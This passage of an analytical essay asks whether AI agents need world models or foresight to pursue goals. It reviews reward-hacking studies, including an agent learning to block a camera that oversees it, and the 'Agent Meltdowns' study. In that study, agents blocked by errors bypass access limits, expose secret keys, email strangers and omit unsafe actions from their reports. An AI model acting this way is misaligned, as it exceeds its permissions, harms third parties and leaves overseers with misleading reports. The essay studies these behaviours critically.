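These experiments are stronger evidence about incentives than about world models. Gemini 1.5 Flash may well have been able to predict how a summary's tone would affect a decision. MONA didn't remove that ability, yet the hack disappeared. So any such ability was not enough to produce the hack, but the result doesn't show whether the ordinarily trained agent needed it.

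Camera Dropbox could be a more direct test of this, because its agents didn't start with a language model's knowledge. But its main experiment used value iteration, which plans with a perfect model by computing the best actions from the transition probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free policy gradient method, and got the same pattern. Heath (2026) reports the final rates from the team's released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. With ordinary PPO, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

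This is good evidence that an agent can learn to disable a safeguard even if neither its training method nor its designers supply a world model. Farquhar and colleagues didn't check the trained network for internal prediction, so it could have developed some. But there is little reason to think it needed to, because it had a great deal of practice and the grid was only 4 by 4.

An agent might avoid a hack only because it never tries it. To rule this out, the researchers ran another test in which they started MONA training with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training removed the behavior. Since this agent had the hack from the start, the missing incentive must explain why it stopped.

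The method does not prevent a coding agent from cheating in a single step, for instance by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues also found that hacking returned when the approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model completed the task from each summary, and its results served as the approval. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries.

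Good approval may be hard to provide. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple learned classifiers, and the best of these agents never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained them very briefly, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, partly because it rules out good strategies that the overseer wouldn't understand.

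### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

When developers train a language model with a policy gradient method, the algorithm is model-free, but the resulting agent may not be. The network starts with extensive knowledge from text, and it can write down what it expects a command to do. Reward hacking by such a network therefore can't show that hacking needs no prediction, though it can show whether the simple process in the corridor, where reward strengthens whatever preceded it, still produces unwanted strategies in a system that starts with far more knowledge.

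In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on small grid worlds described in text. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at a task and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In Boat Race, a task much like CoastRunners, the agent earns rewards for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measures whether it completes laps. All four models learned to step back and forth on a single arrow tile. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Before training, the models had done badly on both measures, so reinforcement learning had created the gap between them.

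Unlike the CoastRunners boat, these agents were not maximizing their reward. Completing laps would have earned a visible reward of about 50, but the agents never tried it because they found the loop immediately and training reinforced it. An agent that could work out the value of a full lap would have done better by both measures, so poor foresight contributed to the unwanted behavior here.

In Island Navigation, each step loses the agent a point, and entering the water ends the episode. Drowning quickly lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search for the goal, so training reinforced heading for the water in the smaller models. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one run, but not in others.

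Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. An algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps made no difference in the two environments where they used it. In Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut costs points only if a supervisor is present, prompting the model to explore delayed the habit of taking the shortcut but didn't prevent it. Giving the model a longer record of its own moves didn't help either. GPT-5-mini, which they tested without further training, wrote in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth in Boat Race, but it kept doing so.

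Something similar can happen outside grid worlds, on tasks closer to the work that companies give AI agents. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports that a language agent rewarded for brevity learned to explore too little on questions that required a chain of tool calls. Nobody had intended this. The agent didn't need to anticipate any benefit from exploring less, because shorter attempts became more common simply by having received more reward.

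Reward hacking is not inevitable, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which the researchers had more trouble than expected getting models to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily. This difference affects how much danger can come from practiced behavior alone. If a model hacks only on problems like those where it was rewarded for hacking, developers can look for the behavior there, but if hacking carries over, the model may also hack on tasks where it was never rewarded for doing so.

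## Reaching goals by feedback instead of prediction

Training gives an agent responses that worked in the past. An agent can also reach a goal through closed-loop feedback, by acting, observing the result and correcting errors after they occur. Premise 1 of the harmlessness argument, that dangerous goal pursuit needs foresight, depends partly on how far such feedback can replace foresight.

### What makes behavior goal-directed

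*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives an influential definition of purposeful behavior. Behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving toward any final condition.

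Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. A stricter test is whether the object reaches the same end from different starting points and after disturbances. A marble in a bowl passes, since it always rolls back to the bottom. But Rosenblueth and colleagues count behavior as purposeful only if the object supplies its own energy, which excludes the marble. Psychologists who run devaluation experiments often use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behavior that changes when the animal stops wanting the outcome. Here it has the broader meaning.

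The 1943 paper then divides purposeful behavior by whether feedback steers it. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after the strike begins can change the movement. Behavior steered by feedback is corrected along the way according to the error that remains. The paper separates predictive from non-predictive behavior only within this feedback class. A bloodhound follows a trail without predicting where it leads, while a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is about to be. Prediction can make the pursuit of a goal more effective, but this definition of pursuit doesn't require it.

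According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Gunners could not steer a shell after firing it, so they had to predict the aircraft's position. A torpedo that can turn toward its target has less need to predict where the target will be.

### A heater that cancels a disturbance it doesn't model

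An integral controller is a feedback device simple enough to follow exactly. Suppose a room would be at 10 °C without heating, and every 100 watts of heater power warms it by 2 degrees, so 500 watts keeps it at 20 °C. Every ten minutes, the controller reads the thermometer and changes the power *u* in proportion to the error *e*, which is 20 minus the temperature:

*u* ← *u* + *ke*

Let *k* be 25 watts per degree. The controller is called "integral" because *u* adds up all the past errors.

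Someone opens a window, which cools the room by 4 degrees. The controller has no sensor for windows and no representation of them. It reads 16 °C and adds 100 watts, which brings the room to 18 °C. Ten minutes later it adds 50 watts, and the room reaches 19 °C. The power eventually settles at 700 watts, with the room at 20 °C and the window still open.

If each watt warms the room by *g* degrees, a correction of *ke* watts removes *gke* degrees from the error, so the next error is

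*e*′ = (1 − *gk*) *e*

Here *gk* is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, and the error halves each time. The window doesn't appear in this equation. The controller would cancel a constant draft from the chimney in the same way, as long as the heater had enough power.

In *Integral action*, a set of engineering lecture notes, Boyd shows that a controller with an integral term cancels any constant disturbance. A controller that responds only to the present error can't do this, because it needs some error to sustain its correction. In Boyd's example of a heated plate, the simpler controller removes three quarters of the lasting error, while the one with an integral term removes all of it.

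The integral controller does depend on one fact about the room, that more power makes it warmer. The error shrinks whenever *gk* is between 0 and 2. *Adaptive integral control of time-delay systems* (Logemann and Townley, 1997) describes a similar result for a wide class of stable systems, where integral control works if a lasting increase in the input raises the output and *k* is small enough. If the heater aged and produced half as much warmth, the room would still reach 20 °C, only more slowly. If the heater cooled the room, each correction would increase the error. The controller never predicts what a change in power will do, though people who argue that every good controller must contain a model might count its dependence on this fact as one.

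### Bacteria, fielders and toy cars

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. Suppose a run lasts two seconds when it leads toward food and one second when it leads away, and half the runs go each way. The cell spends two seconds approaching for every second retreating, so on average it moves toward the food at a third of its swimming speed, without ever representing where the food is.

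To do this, the cell has to respond to changes in concentration instead of the level. *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) explains that feedback resets the cell's sensing, so it can detect changes against many different backgrounds. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits Yi and others with showing that this reset comes from integral feedback. The cell cancels a constant background much as the heater cancels a constant draft.

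A baseball outfielder can catch a fly ball by a comparable rule. Ignoring air resistance, let *T* be the ball's total flight time in seconds and *v* its horizontal speed in meters per second. At time *t* its height is 4.9*t*(*T* − *t*) meters, and its horizontal distance from the landing spot is *v*(*T* − *t*). For a fielder standing on that spot, the angle θ at which they look up at the ball therefore satisfies

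tan θ = 4.9*t*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = 4.9*t* / *v*

If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, the flight time cancels and tan θ rises at a steady rate. If the ball will land behind the fielder, tan θ rises faster and faster, and if it will land in front, the rise slows down. A fielder who runs back when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows down reaches the landing point without calculating where it is.

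Heading for where a target is going to be is weak evidence of foresight, which makes it hard to classify behavior as predictive by watching it. An observer would call both the fielder and the cat predictive because they do this, but the fielder may only be correcting an angle, and the cat could intercept the mouse by running so that the mouse stays in a constant direction. Tolman's rats present the same problem, since they might have been running toward a lamp.

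Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT on similar principles. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. He added that the trick is to sense it "appropriately and often enough". Two of his robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars with four one-bit sensors each, and their whole program fit on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer of the program avoided obstacles, another made the car wander, and a third drew it toward anything that moved. Together they made the car follow a moving object at a short distance, although no layer had that as its goal.

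Brooks's best-known paper on this approach is "Intelligence without representation". A later historical article with the same title quotes his remark that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all. The dispute about representation is broader than the one about foresight, since a robot can represent an obstacle in front of it without predicting what will happen if it turns.

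### When feedback can replace foresight

The cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) described the limits of this kind of control in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks. It works only where the surroundings offer enough perceptible cues to determine actions without "irreversibly bad downstream effects". A jigsaw puzzle meets this condition well because the player can try a piece and take it out again, and placing one piece correctly never prevents another from fitting.

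Feedback can guide only part of preparing tea, such as the pouring and stirring. Someone has to work out beforehand how many cups the guests need and whether the loaded tray will stay stable on the way to the parlor. Kirsh allows that a creature might instead be "pre-tuned to the future". An agent that had practiced on thousands of tea parties might be tuned this way.

The heater example and Kirsh's argument suggest that feedback can replace prediction when errors show quickly, signals are informative, attempts use few resources, and mistakes can be undone.

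The heater shows why speed matters. Suppose its thermometer readings arrive 30 minutes late and nothing else changes. The room now responds very differently to the open window:

| Minutes after the window opens | Up-to-date readings | Readings 30 minutes old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 °C | 16 °C |
| 20 | 19 °C | 16 °C |
| 40 | 19.75 °C | 18 °C |
| 60 | 19.94 °C | 22 °C |
| 80 | 19.98 °C | 25 °C |
| 100 | 20 °C | 24 °C |
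| 120 | 20 °C | 19.5 °C |
| 150 | 20 °C | 14 °C |

By the time the delayed readings show that the room is warm enough, the controller has been adding unneeded heat for half an hour. It then cuts the power for too long, and each temperature swing is larger than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient brings a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

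Lowering *k* to 5 watts per degree stops the swings, but the room then needs 160 minutes instead of 30 to come within half a degree of its target. A controller that tracked the heat it had already added and calculated its effect on the room could correct quickly without overshooting, but it would need a model of the room. Prediction therefore becomes more valuable as feedback gets slower.

Fast feedback is of little use if it doesn't show what to change. A four-digit lock that shows only whether the whole code is right takes about 5,000 guesses on average. If it clicked at each correct digit, it would take at most 40. A program that can make a thousand guesses a second can quickly open even the lock that doesn't click, unless an alarm sounds after the third guess. Trial and error is then no longer a workable substitute for knowing the code, because each wrong guess brings the alarm closer.

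Whether a mistake can be undone often depends on what else is in the room. A swing to 25 °C does no lasting damage to a sofa, but it could kill fish that can't survive above 24 °C. The controller would still bring the room back toward 20 °C, and the deaths wouldn't affect its performance, because its thermometer measures only temperature.

The main difficulty for premise 1 is that feedback can support competent goal pursuit if the conditions hold for the goal, even if they fail for the harm. An intruder's program gets immediate feedback on whether a password worked, and a failed guess hardly hinders it. The account's owner may not notice the theft for months and may never recover what was lost, but this doesn't make the program worse at getting in.

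### Agents that run code and read the errors

Computers often satisfy the conditions unusually well. *Intelligence without Robots*, another reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for studying complete agents. A language-model agent working there can run a program and see within seconds which line failed. It can usually try again easily, and it can restore a damaged file from a saved copy. LeCun attributes AI's success at coding to the task's symbolic character, but good feedback may be part of the reason.

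Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) argue in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* that external memory, search, retries and checks after each action can partly compensate for a language model's limited ability to predict consequences. They tested two agent systems on 100 tasks. OpenClaw fully completed only 31% and NanoBot 25%, so access to tools and feedback was far from enough for reliable success. The tests didn't measure how much feedback helped, because they didn't compare the systems with and without it.

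Feedback can also lead an agent to cause harm. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, tested what happens when an ordinary error blocks an agent's task and nobody is trying to mislead it. They ran the agents in isolated software containers that produced seven kinds of error. In the four local scenarios, a file was missing, a script lacked a software package it needed, or a file required extra permissions. On the web, the page was missing, lacked the requested details, or was blocked because of too many requests. The web tasks used copies of ten researchers' home pages so that the agents would not flood the real ones with requests. The models came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

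About 65% of the runs with an error (1,297 of 2,000) included at least one unsafe behavior of medium or high severity. The agents probed websites for unlisted pages, got around access limits, emailed strangers through a simulated mail tool and disclosed private data. A language model graded the runs, and its labels for the type of behavior matched those of human experts 96.5% of the time. The 406 successful runs without an error included only one unsafe behavior of medium severity and none of high severity, so the errors contributed to the unsafe behavior.

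One agent had to fetch and analyze a dataset from a website that kept refusing its requests. It searched the site's directories, tried an internet archive and went through an outside proxy, where it found the owner's résumé. It then emailed the owner to ask for the file and searched the owner's GitHub account until time ran out. Another agent lacked permission to read a file. It discovered that it had administrator rights and printed all of the machine's environment variables, which exposed both the secret in the file and the researchers' OpenAI key.

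These agents resemble the integral controller in how they respond to persistent failure. The controller increases its correction for as long as an error persists, which is how it compensates for an open window. But it also keeps calling for more heat when the heater is already at full power and the room is still cold. Several of the agents' tasks couldn't be completed by legitimate means because the file or the requested details didn't exist. The agents should have stopped, but they often treated the continuing failure as a reason to try something broader.

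Feedback can also mislead an agent. One agent requested a missing data file and received a web page with a success code. It read the page's source code as a table, saved the result and reported meaningless findings from it. The user could not easily have corrected such mistakes either, because final reports across all models omitted 41% of the medium- and high-severity behaviors the agents had successfully carried out.

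The 65% figure describes what agents did after hitting these errors, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in everyday use. Some cases are also debatable. In one, the user asked for a protected file and the machine allowed administrator access without a password, so using that access may not seem like much of a violation. Still, the same pattern appeared with every combination of model and agent software the researchers tested.

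More exploration was associated with more harm. Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with a meltdown were longer on average than those without. This association doesn't prove that exploring caused the harm, since longer runs have more opportunities for it. Jha and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps in a run, but in a preliminary analysis this made the agents much less useful.

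The experiment didn't test whether the agents foresaw the results of their actions. An agent that emails a stranger may well predict that the stranger will get the email. More "thinking effort" before acting did not reduce the rate of meltdowns, and five of the 13 types of unsafe behavior became steadily more common in more capable OpenAI models. Even if these agents lacked foresight, they still got around obstacles.

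### Repairing harm after it happens

Agents' mistakes would be less worrying if agents could reliably repair them. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a set of 50 tasks for studying this. Each task starts on a Linux desktop where an agent has already caused some harm, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to repair the harm.

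The experiment compared three versions of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The basic version started working right away. The other two wrote ten recovery plans and selected one before acting. In one, GPT-4.1 chose the plan using a written list of what people value in a recovery, such as a high chance of success and few new harms. In the other, a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons of plans chose it.

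Human judges then chose the better of two complete attempts. The version with the trained model scored 120 points above the basic agent on a scale like chess ratings, which means judges would prefer it about 67% of the time. The version with the written list scored 75 points above the basic agent, so judges would prefer it about 61% of the time. Both versions had their clearest advantage when the agent was limited to 15 steps.

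That pattern fits the condition about attempts using few resources, because an agent with few steps has little room for false starts and gains more from choosing a good plan first. Even repairing harm seems to have benefited from some foresight here. However, the selection also depended on factors such as communication and respect for the user's choices, so better prediction may explain only part of the improvement.

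The ratings are relative, so they don't measure how often any version fully repaired the damage. BackBench also doesn't test whether the agent notices an error, which feedback depends on, because the agent starts out knowing that something has gone wrong. In *Agent Meltdowns*, agents often continued as if nothing had gone wrong. Some harm also can't be undone. In one BackBench task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public channel. It can delete the message and share the file again in the right place, but anyone who opened the spreadsheet in the meantime has already seen the information.

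## The good regulator theorem and what it proves

An integral controller can hold a room at 20 °C with a window open, although nothing in it represents the window. A famous theorem seems to imply that the controller must still contain a model. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove the claim in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They used "regulator" to mean anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances. They concluded that anyone designing a regulator has to make a model, and that a brain can regulate well only by forming models of its environment.

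If "model" here meant a world model, the theorem would come close to proving the first two premises of the harmlessness argument, since it would imply that an agent without a world model could not regulate anything well, let alone pursue a dangerous goal. Some researchers read it roughly this way. Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada, in a 2013 paper that Thobani cites in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, took the theorem as proof that the brain needs a model, and they had in mind one that can simulate possible futures. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also treats the theorem as establishing that regulation requires an internal model, but it counts even a thermostat as having one.

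### The setup

One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the hunter's posture vary from shot to shot, and the hunter has to respond so that the shot hits anyway. In general, the system is in a state *S*, the regulator makes a response *R*, and the two together determine the outcome:

*Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*)

The regulator's behavior is a set of probabilities, *p*(*R* | *S*), for each response in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

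*H*(*Z*) = Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ (1/*p*(*z*))

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 if there are only two possible outcomes and they are equally likely. Conant and Ashby considered defining success as keeping the outcome within a set of good ones. They chose entropy instead because it works even for outcomes that people can classify but not measure.

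### The proof, with three kinds of weather

Suppose a device can heat a room, do nothing or open the window. Half of all days are cold, a quarter are mild and a quarter are sunny. The table gives ψ, the room's temperature for each combination:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 15 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild | 25 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Sunny | 30 °C | 25 °C | 20 °C |

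The first step of the proof is to show that an optimal regulator never lets the same state lead to different outcomes. Suppose the device heats on cold days and opens the window on sunny ones, but on mild days it tosses a coin and either heats or does nothing. The room is then at 20 °C on seven days in eight and at 25 °C on the eighth, so the entropy is

7/8 × log₂ (8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 ≈ 0.54

Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy. If the device does nothing on every mild day, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy falls to 0. The same change would improve any regulator that lets one state lead to two outcomes, so no such regulator can be optimal.

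However, several responses may lead to the same outcome. Suppose that on mild days the device tosses a coin to choose between doing nothing and opening the window. The room is at 20 °C either way, so this device is optimal too, although the weather doesn't determine its response. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. The second step is to always pick the same one of the two responses, which leaves the outcome unchanged.

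The remaining rule has exactly one response for each state, such as heating when it is cold, doing nothing when it is mild and opening the window when it is sunny. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always has this form, *R* = *h*(*S*). Conant and Ashby's "model" is the mapping *h*.

### How much less this is than the title

The device that tosses a coin to choose between doing nothing and opening the window is a counterexample to the title. It regulates perfectly, but its response is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and reply that all such regulators are needlessly complex. Thobani objects that a regulator without randomness may not be simpler to build, since removing noise can take extra work. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the 1970 paper doesn't prove its title even on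 its own terms. They credit the mathematician John Baez and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth with noticing this earlier.

In a 2016 blog post, Baez wrote that he "got stuck" on the original paper because it used basic notation in nonstandard ways and didn't clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion, so he gave his own guess at the theorem's core. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth wrote that the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a math paper.

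His main complaint is about the word "model". A regulator that received the state and returned it unchanged would count as a model of a system of any complexity. The mapping can also discard information. A device that opens the window on both mild and sunny days is just as simple and successful as one that does nothing on mild days, but its response doesn't reveal which kind of day it was. Conant and Ashby's summary claims an isomorphism, which usually means a one-to-one match, but a mapping that discards information is not one-to-one. Thobani gives an extreme case in which the ground slopes so that a golf ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a function of where the hole is, because a constant is a function of anything. Conant and Ashby conceded that it might seem possible to make almost any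 claim of this kind true by adjusting the definitions.

The proof also makes the regulator's task much easier than a real agent's. In Conant and Ashby's diagram, the regulator receives information about the disturbances, but in the proof they choose its response directly for each state *S*. This gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the state, as Wentworth points out, so the device never has to work out from a blurry camera image whether it is a mild day.

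Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result. If a heater kept the room at 40 °C every day, the temperature would have an entropy of 0. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a regulator that could sometimes clean up streets full of garbage but gets a more predictable outcome by doing nothing. Wentworth considers this a minor problem, because one can choose the outcome variable so that minimizing its entropy amounts to maximizing whatever one values.

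The theorem doesn't require the regulator to predict anything, which is its most important gap for the question of foresight. The table, ψ, lists the consequences of the device's actions, and the theorem does not imply that the device contains any part of it. The device needs only three rules, one for each kind of weather. Someone who knew that it kept the room at 20 °C could infer from these rules what its three chosen actions lead to, but would learn nothing about the table's other six entries. The designer may have needed the whole table to find the best rules, or may have found them by trial and error.

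The theorem also doesn't cover regulators that are good but not optimal. Conant and Ashby call regulation by feedback "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. When the window opened, the heater's room fell to 16 °C before it recovered, so the outcome was not constant. Conant and Ashby say that the theorem applies to the best feedback regulators too, but Wentworth replies that it is then trivial. Either way, an agent that usually reaches its goal after a few corrections doesn't have to meet the theorem's conditions.

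### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first gives the regulator an observation, *X*, instead of the state, *S*. If *X* contains enough information to determine *S*, the simplest optimal regulator's response is still a function of *S*. It behaves as if it first reconstructed the state and then acted on it, but it may not do so. A device with a camera could map the image directly to an action.

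Observations usually leave some doubt about the state, so in the next stage the regulator maximizes expected utility using the posterior *P*(*S* | *X*), the probability of each possible state given the observation, in place of the state itself. If two observations have the same posterior, the regulator faces the same choice after either one, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way.

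The last stage adds a memory, and only here does the regulator have to contain something that deserves to be called a model. The regulator receives *X*, stores some information *M* from it, later receives *Y*, and then chooses its response using only *M* and *Y*. Suppose a household robot looks through the rooms in the evening and gets a request the next morning. Wentworth proves that *M* must be equivalent to the posterior under four conditions:

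- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in more than one stage, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it acts.
- Storage is costly, so *M* contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The later information can pose enough different problems. For any two different posteriors, at least one value of *Y* has to call for different responses.

The proof compares two evenings. If the robot has the same posterior after both, the same strategy is best after both, so a memory that distinguished them would store more than necessary. If the posteriors differ, the best response to some request also differs, so a memory that treated the evenings alike would sometimes lead to a mistake. *M* therefore has a single, distinct value for each posterior.

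The result depends mostly on the fourth condition. If people only ever ask for the keys, the robot can forget everything else it saw, but if they may ask for anything in the house, it has to remember where everything is and how sure it is. Suppose it was 80% sure after one evening that the keys were in the hall, and 60% sure after another. Its memory has to preserve that difference if some request makes searching the hall worthwhile only when the probability is above 70%.

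Such a memory is a model in Marcus's sense, a representation of how things are, but it need not include what an action would do to them. A commenter on the post points out that many different systems can lead to the same *M*, so nobody could recover the transition function from *M* alone. The robot might store the exact position of the rug but not the fact that crossing it spills the tea. The fixed rule that turns *M* and *Y* into an action might be the only part of the robot that reflects the danger of crossing, much as a model-free robot's scores reflect past spills.

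### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more rigorous relative of the theorem, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed for linear systems in the 1970s. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, summarizes it as the claim that a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track. The principle also applies to disturbances the controller has to cancel.

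The integral controller is a simple example. Its rule for the heater's power was *u* ← *u* + *ke*, so once the error *e* is zero, the power stays constant. The draft from the open window also stays constant, and the controller's "model" of the draft is just this shared behavior.

A constant power setting can't cancel a changing disturbance. Suppose a faulty fan warms the room by 2 degrees for ten minutes, cools it by 2 degrees for the next ten, and so on. The integral controller always responds to the previous ten minutes, so the room ends up swinging 2.7 degrees to either side of 20 °C, compared with 2 degrees if the controller left the power at 500 watts. To cancel the fan exactly, the power has to alternate between 400 and 600 watts, even when there is no error left to correct. The controller must therefore contain something that alternates in step with the fan.

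The controller anticipates the fan, since it raises the power just as the cold air arrives, but it doesn't anticipate the effects of its own actions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, emphasize that the source of the disturbance runs by itself, without any influence from the controller. The principle thus requires a model only of the part of the world that the agent's actions don't change. A burglar who slips past a guard on a fixed round needs to match the guard's timing, but he doesn't need to know what would happen if he were caught.

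Wonham's conditions are demanding. He assumes that the error eventually disappears from any starting point, that the controller receives outside input only while there is an error, and that the sequence of the controller's states would be enough to identify the state of the outside source. In a second version, the error has to disappear even after the system's parameters change, which implies that the controller must use error feedback as well as an internal model. The classical result covers only linear systems. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) states that no complete nonlinear counterpart offers the same guarantees without further assumptions about the system's structure.

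Even with these conditions, the principle may count too many things as models. Thobani describes a bicycle's suspension spring as a controller that keeps the frame level. With suitable definitions of the states and a simple pattern of bumps, the spring satisfies all the conditions, and its length mirrors the height of the ground. But it does so only because the ground is pushing on it, and nobody could run the spring by itself to predict the road ahead. Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its actions. *The Internal Model Principle A Straightforward Explanation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers whether the principle's "model" corresponds to an agent's world model and gives a short answer between "sort of" and "no". Wonham himself writes that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence".

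Ruffini avoids the restriction to linear systems by further weakening the definition of "model". He compares the system's output with the regulator switched on and off, and measures each output's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The more the regulator simplifies the output, the less likely the regulator and system are to share only a little information. He counts any such shared information as a model, even if it doesn't include a working copy of the system.

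### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, by redefining what it means to have a model. Their agent has internal states *x*, each with a fixed action, and changes state in response to sensor readings. The environment has states *y*. An observer decides which combinations of *x* and *y* are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set *K* of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

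Suppose a pump keeps the water in a leaking tank between 38 and 44 centimeters deep. The level rises a centimeter a minute while the pump runs and falls at the same rate while it is off. The pump starts when the level falls to 40 and stops when it rises to 42. Once this cycle is under way, the level after each reading is 40 or 41 if the pump is running and 41 or 42 if it is off. These four combinations of level and pump state form a set *K*.

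The observer can now attribute a belief to each state of the pump, namely every water level that *K* combines with that state:

*B*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *K*}

The observer attributes to the running pump the belief that the level is 40 or 41. A person with that belief would expect a level of 41 or 42 after another minute of pumping, and would conclude from a reading of 42 that the level is 42. The pump stops at that reading, and the observer now attributes to it the belief that the level is 41 or 42. This belief is less precise than the person's but consistent with it, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information.

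This is always true of the beliefs because the system never leaves *K*. Any level that follows from an action and a reading forms a combination with the pump's new state that is in *K*, so the new belief includes that level. Every level in the belief is also good, since *K* contains only good combinations. The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, given *K*, exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

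Of these theorems, this one has the model closest to LeCun's definition, because the beliefs change according to what each action does to the environment. But the prediction that pumping raises the level is part of the observer's description, and the pump itself may not contain it. A second observer could choose a larger set *K* and say that the running pump believes only that the level is between 38 and 43. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

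They also accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has a single state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated the world around it is. At the other extreme, they describe a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's attributed beliefs would match what the detective knows. The theorem covers both cases and doesn't determine where between them a given agent lies.

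### What the theorems add to an argument about danger

The harmlessness argument works only if dangerous agents must have a model and language-model agents lack one, in the same sense of "model". Defining a model as Conant and Ashby's mapping or as Virgo and colleagues' attributed beliefs supports the first claim but makes the second false. In the attributed sense, even a doorstop has a model. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) interprets the good regulator theorem similarly broadly, with "model" covering everything from full predictive models to the largely preset movement patterns of a tiny worm. On that reading, a simple system can have a model and can be effective without a full predictive one.

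The theorems are equally weak support for the opposite argument, that AI agents must have foresight because they are competent. One reader of Wentworth's post read it as a fairly rigorous argument that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. The training data would be *X*, the network's weights *M*, and the inputs it receives after training *Y*. Wentworth agreed with the outline but said that each network would need its own careful setup. Real networks also don't perform optimally or store as little information as possible, and even if a network met the theorems' conditions exactly, this would establish only that its weights represent how things are.

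The optimality requirement limits what these results imply about harm, because a program can do harm without being optimal. A program that tries stolen passwords and breaks into one account in a hundred is not optimal by Conant and Ashby's standard, since a program that never got in would have a more predictable outcome. Their theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, and neither do Wentworth's and Wonham's results.

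Wentworth's conditions are more useful as a guide to which agents would need to store a lot about the world. The robot that throws out passports does the same job every day and can forget each room as soon as it leaves. An intruder that explores a company's network on Monday without knowing what it will need on Friday is much closer to the case Wentworth describes. But if it has plenty of storage, this intruder can save everything it reads, as a language-model agent can by writing to a file, and then its memory doesn't have to be a model. It would still have to use those files to choose effective actions on Friday, and which actions are effective depends on what they lead to. Richens and colleagues' result about agents with many goals addresses that problem directly.

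## The theorem that general agents contain world models

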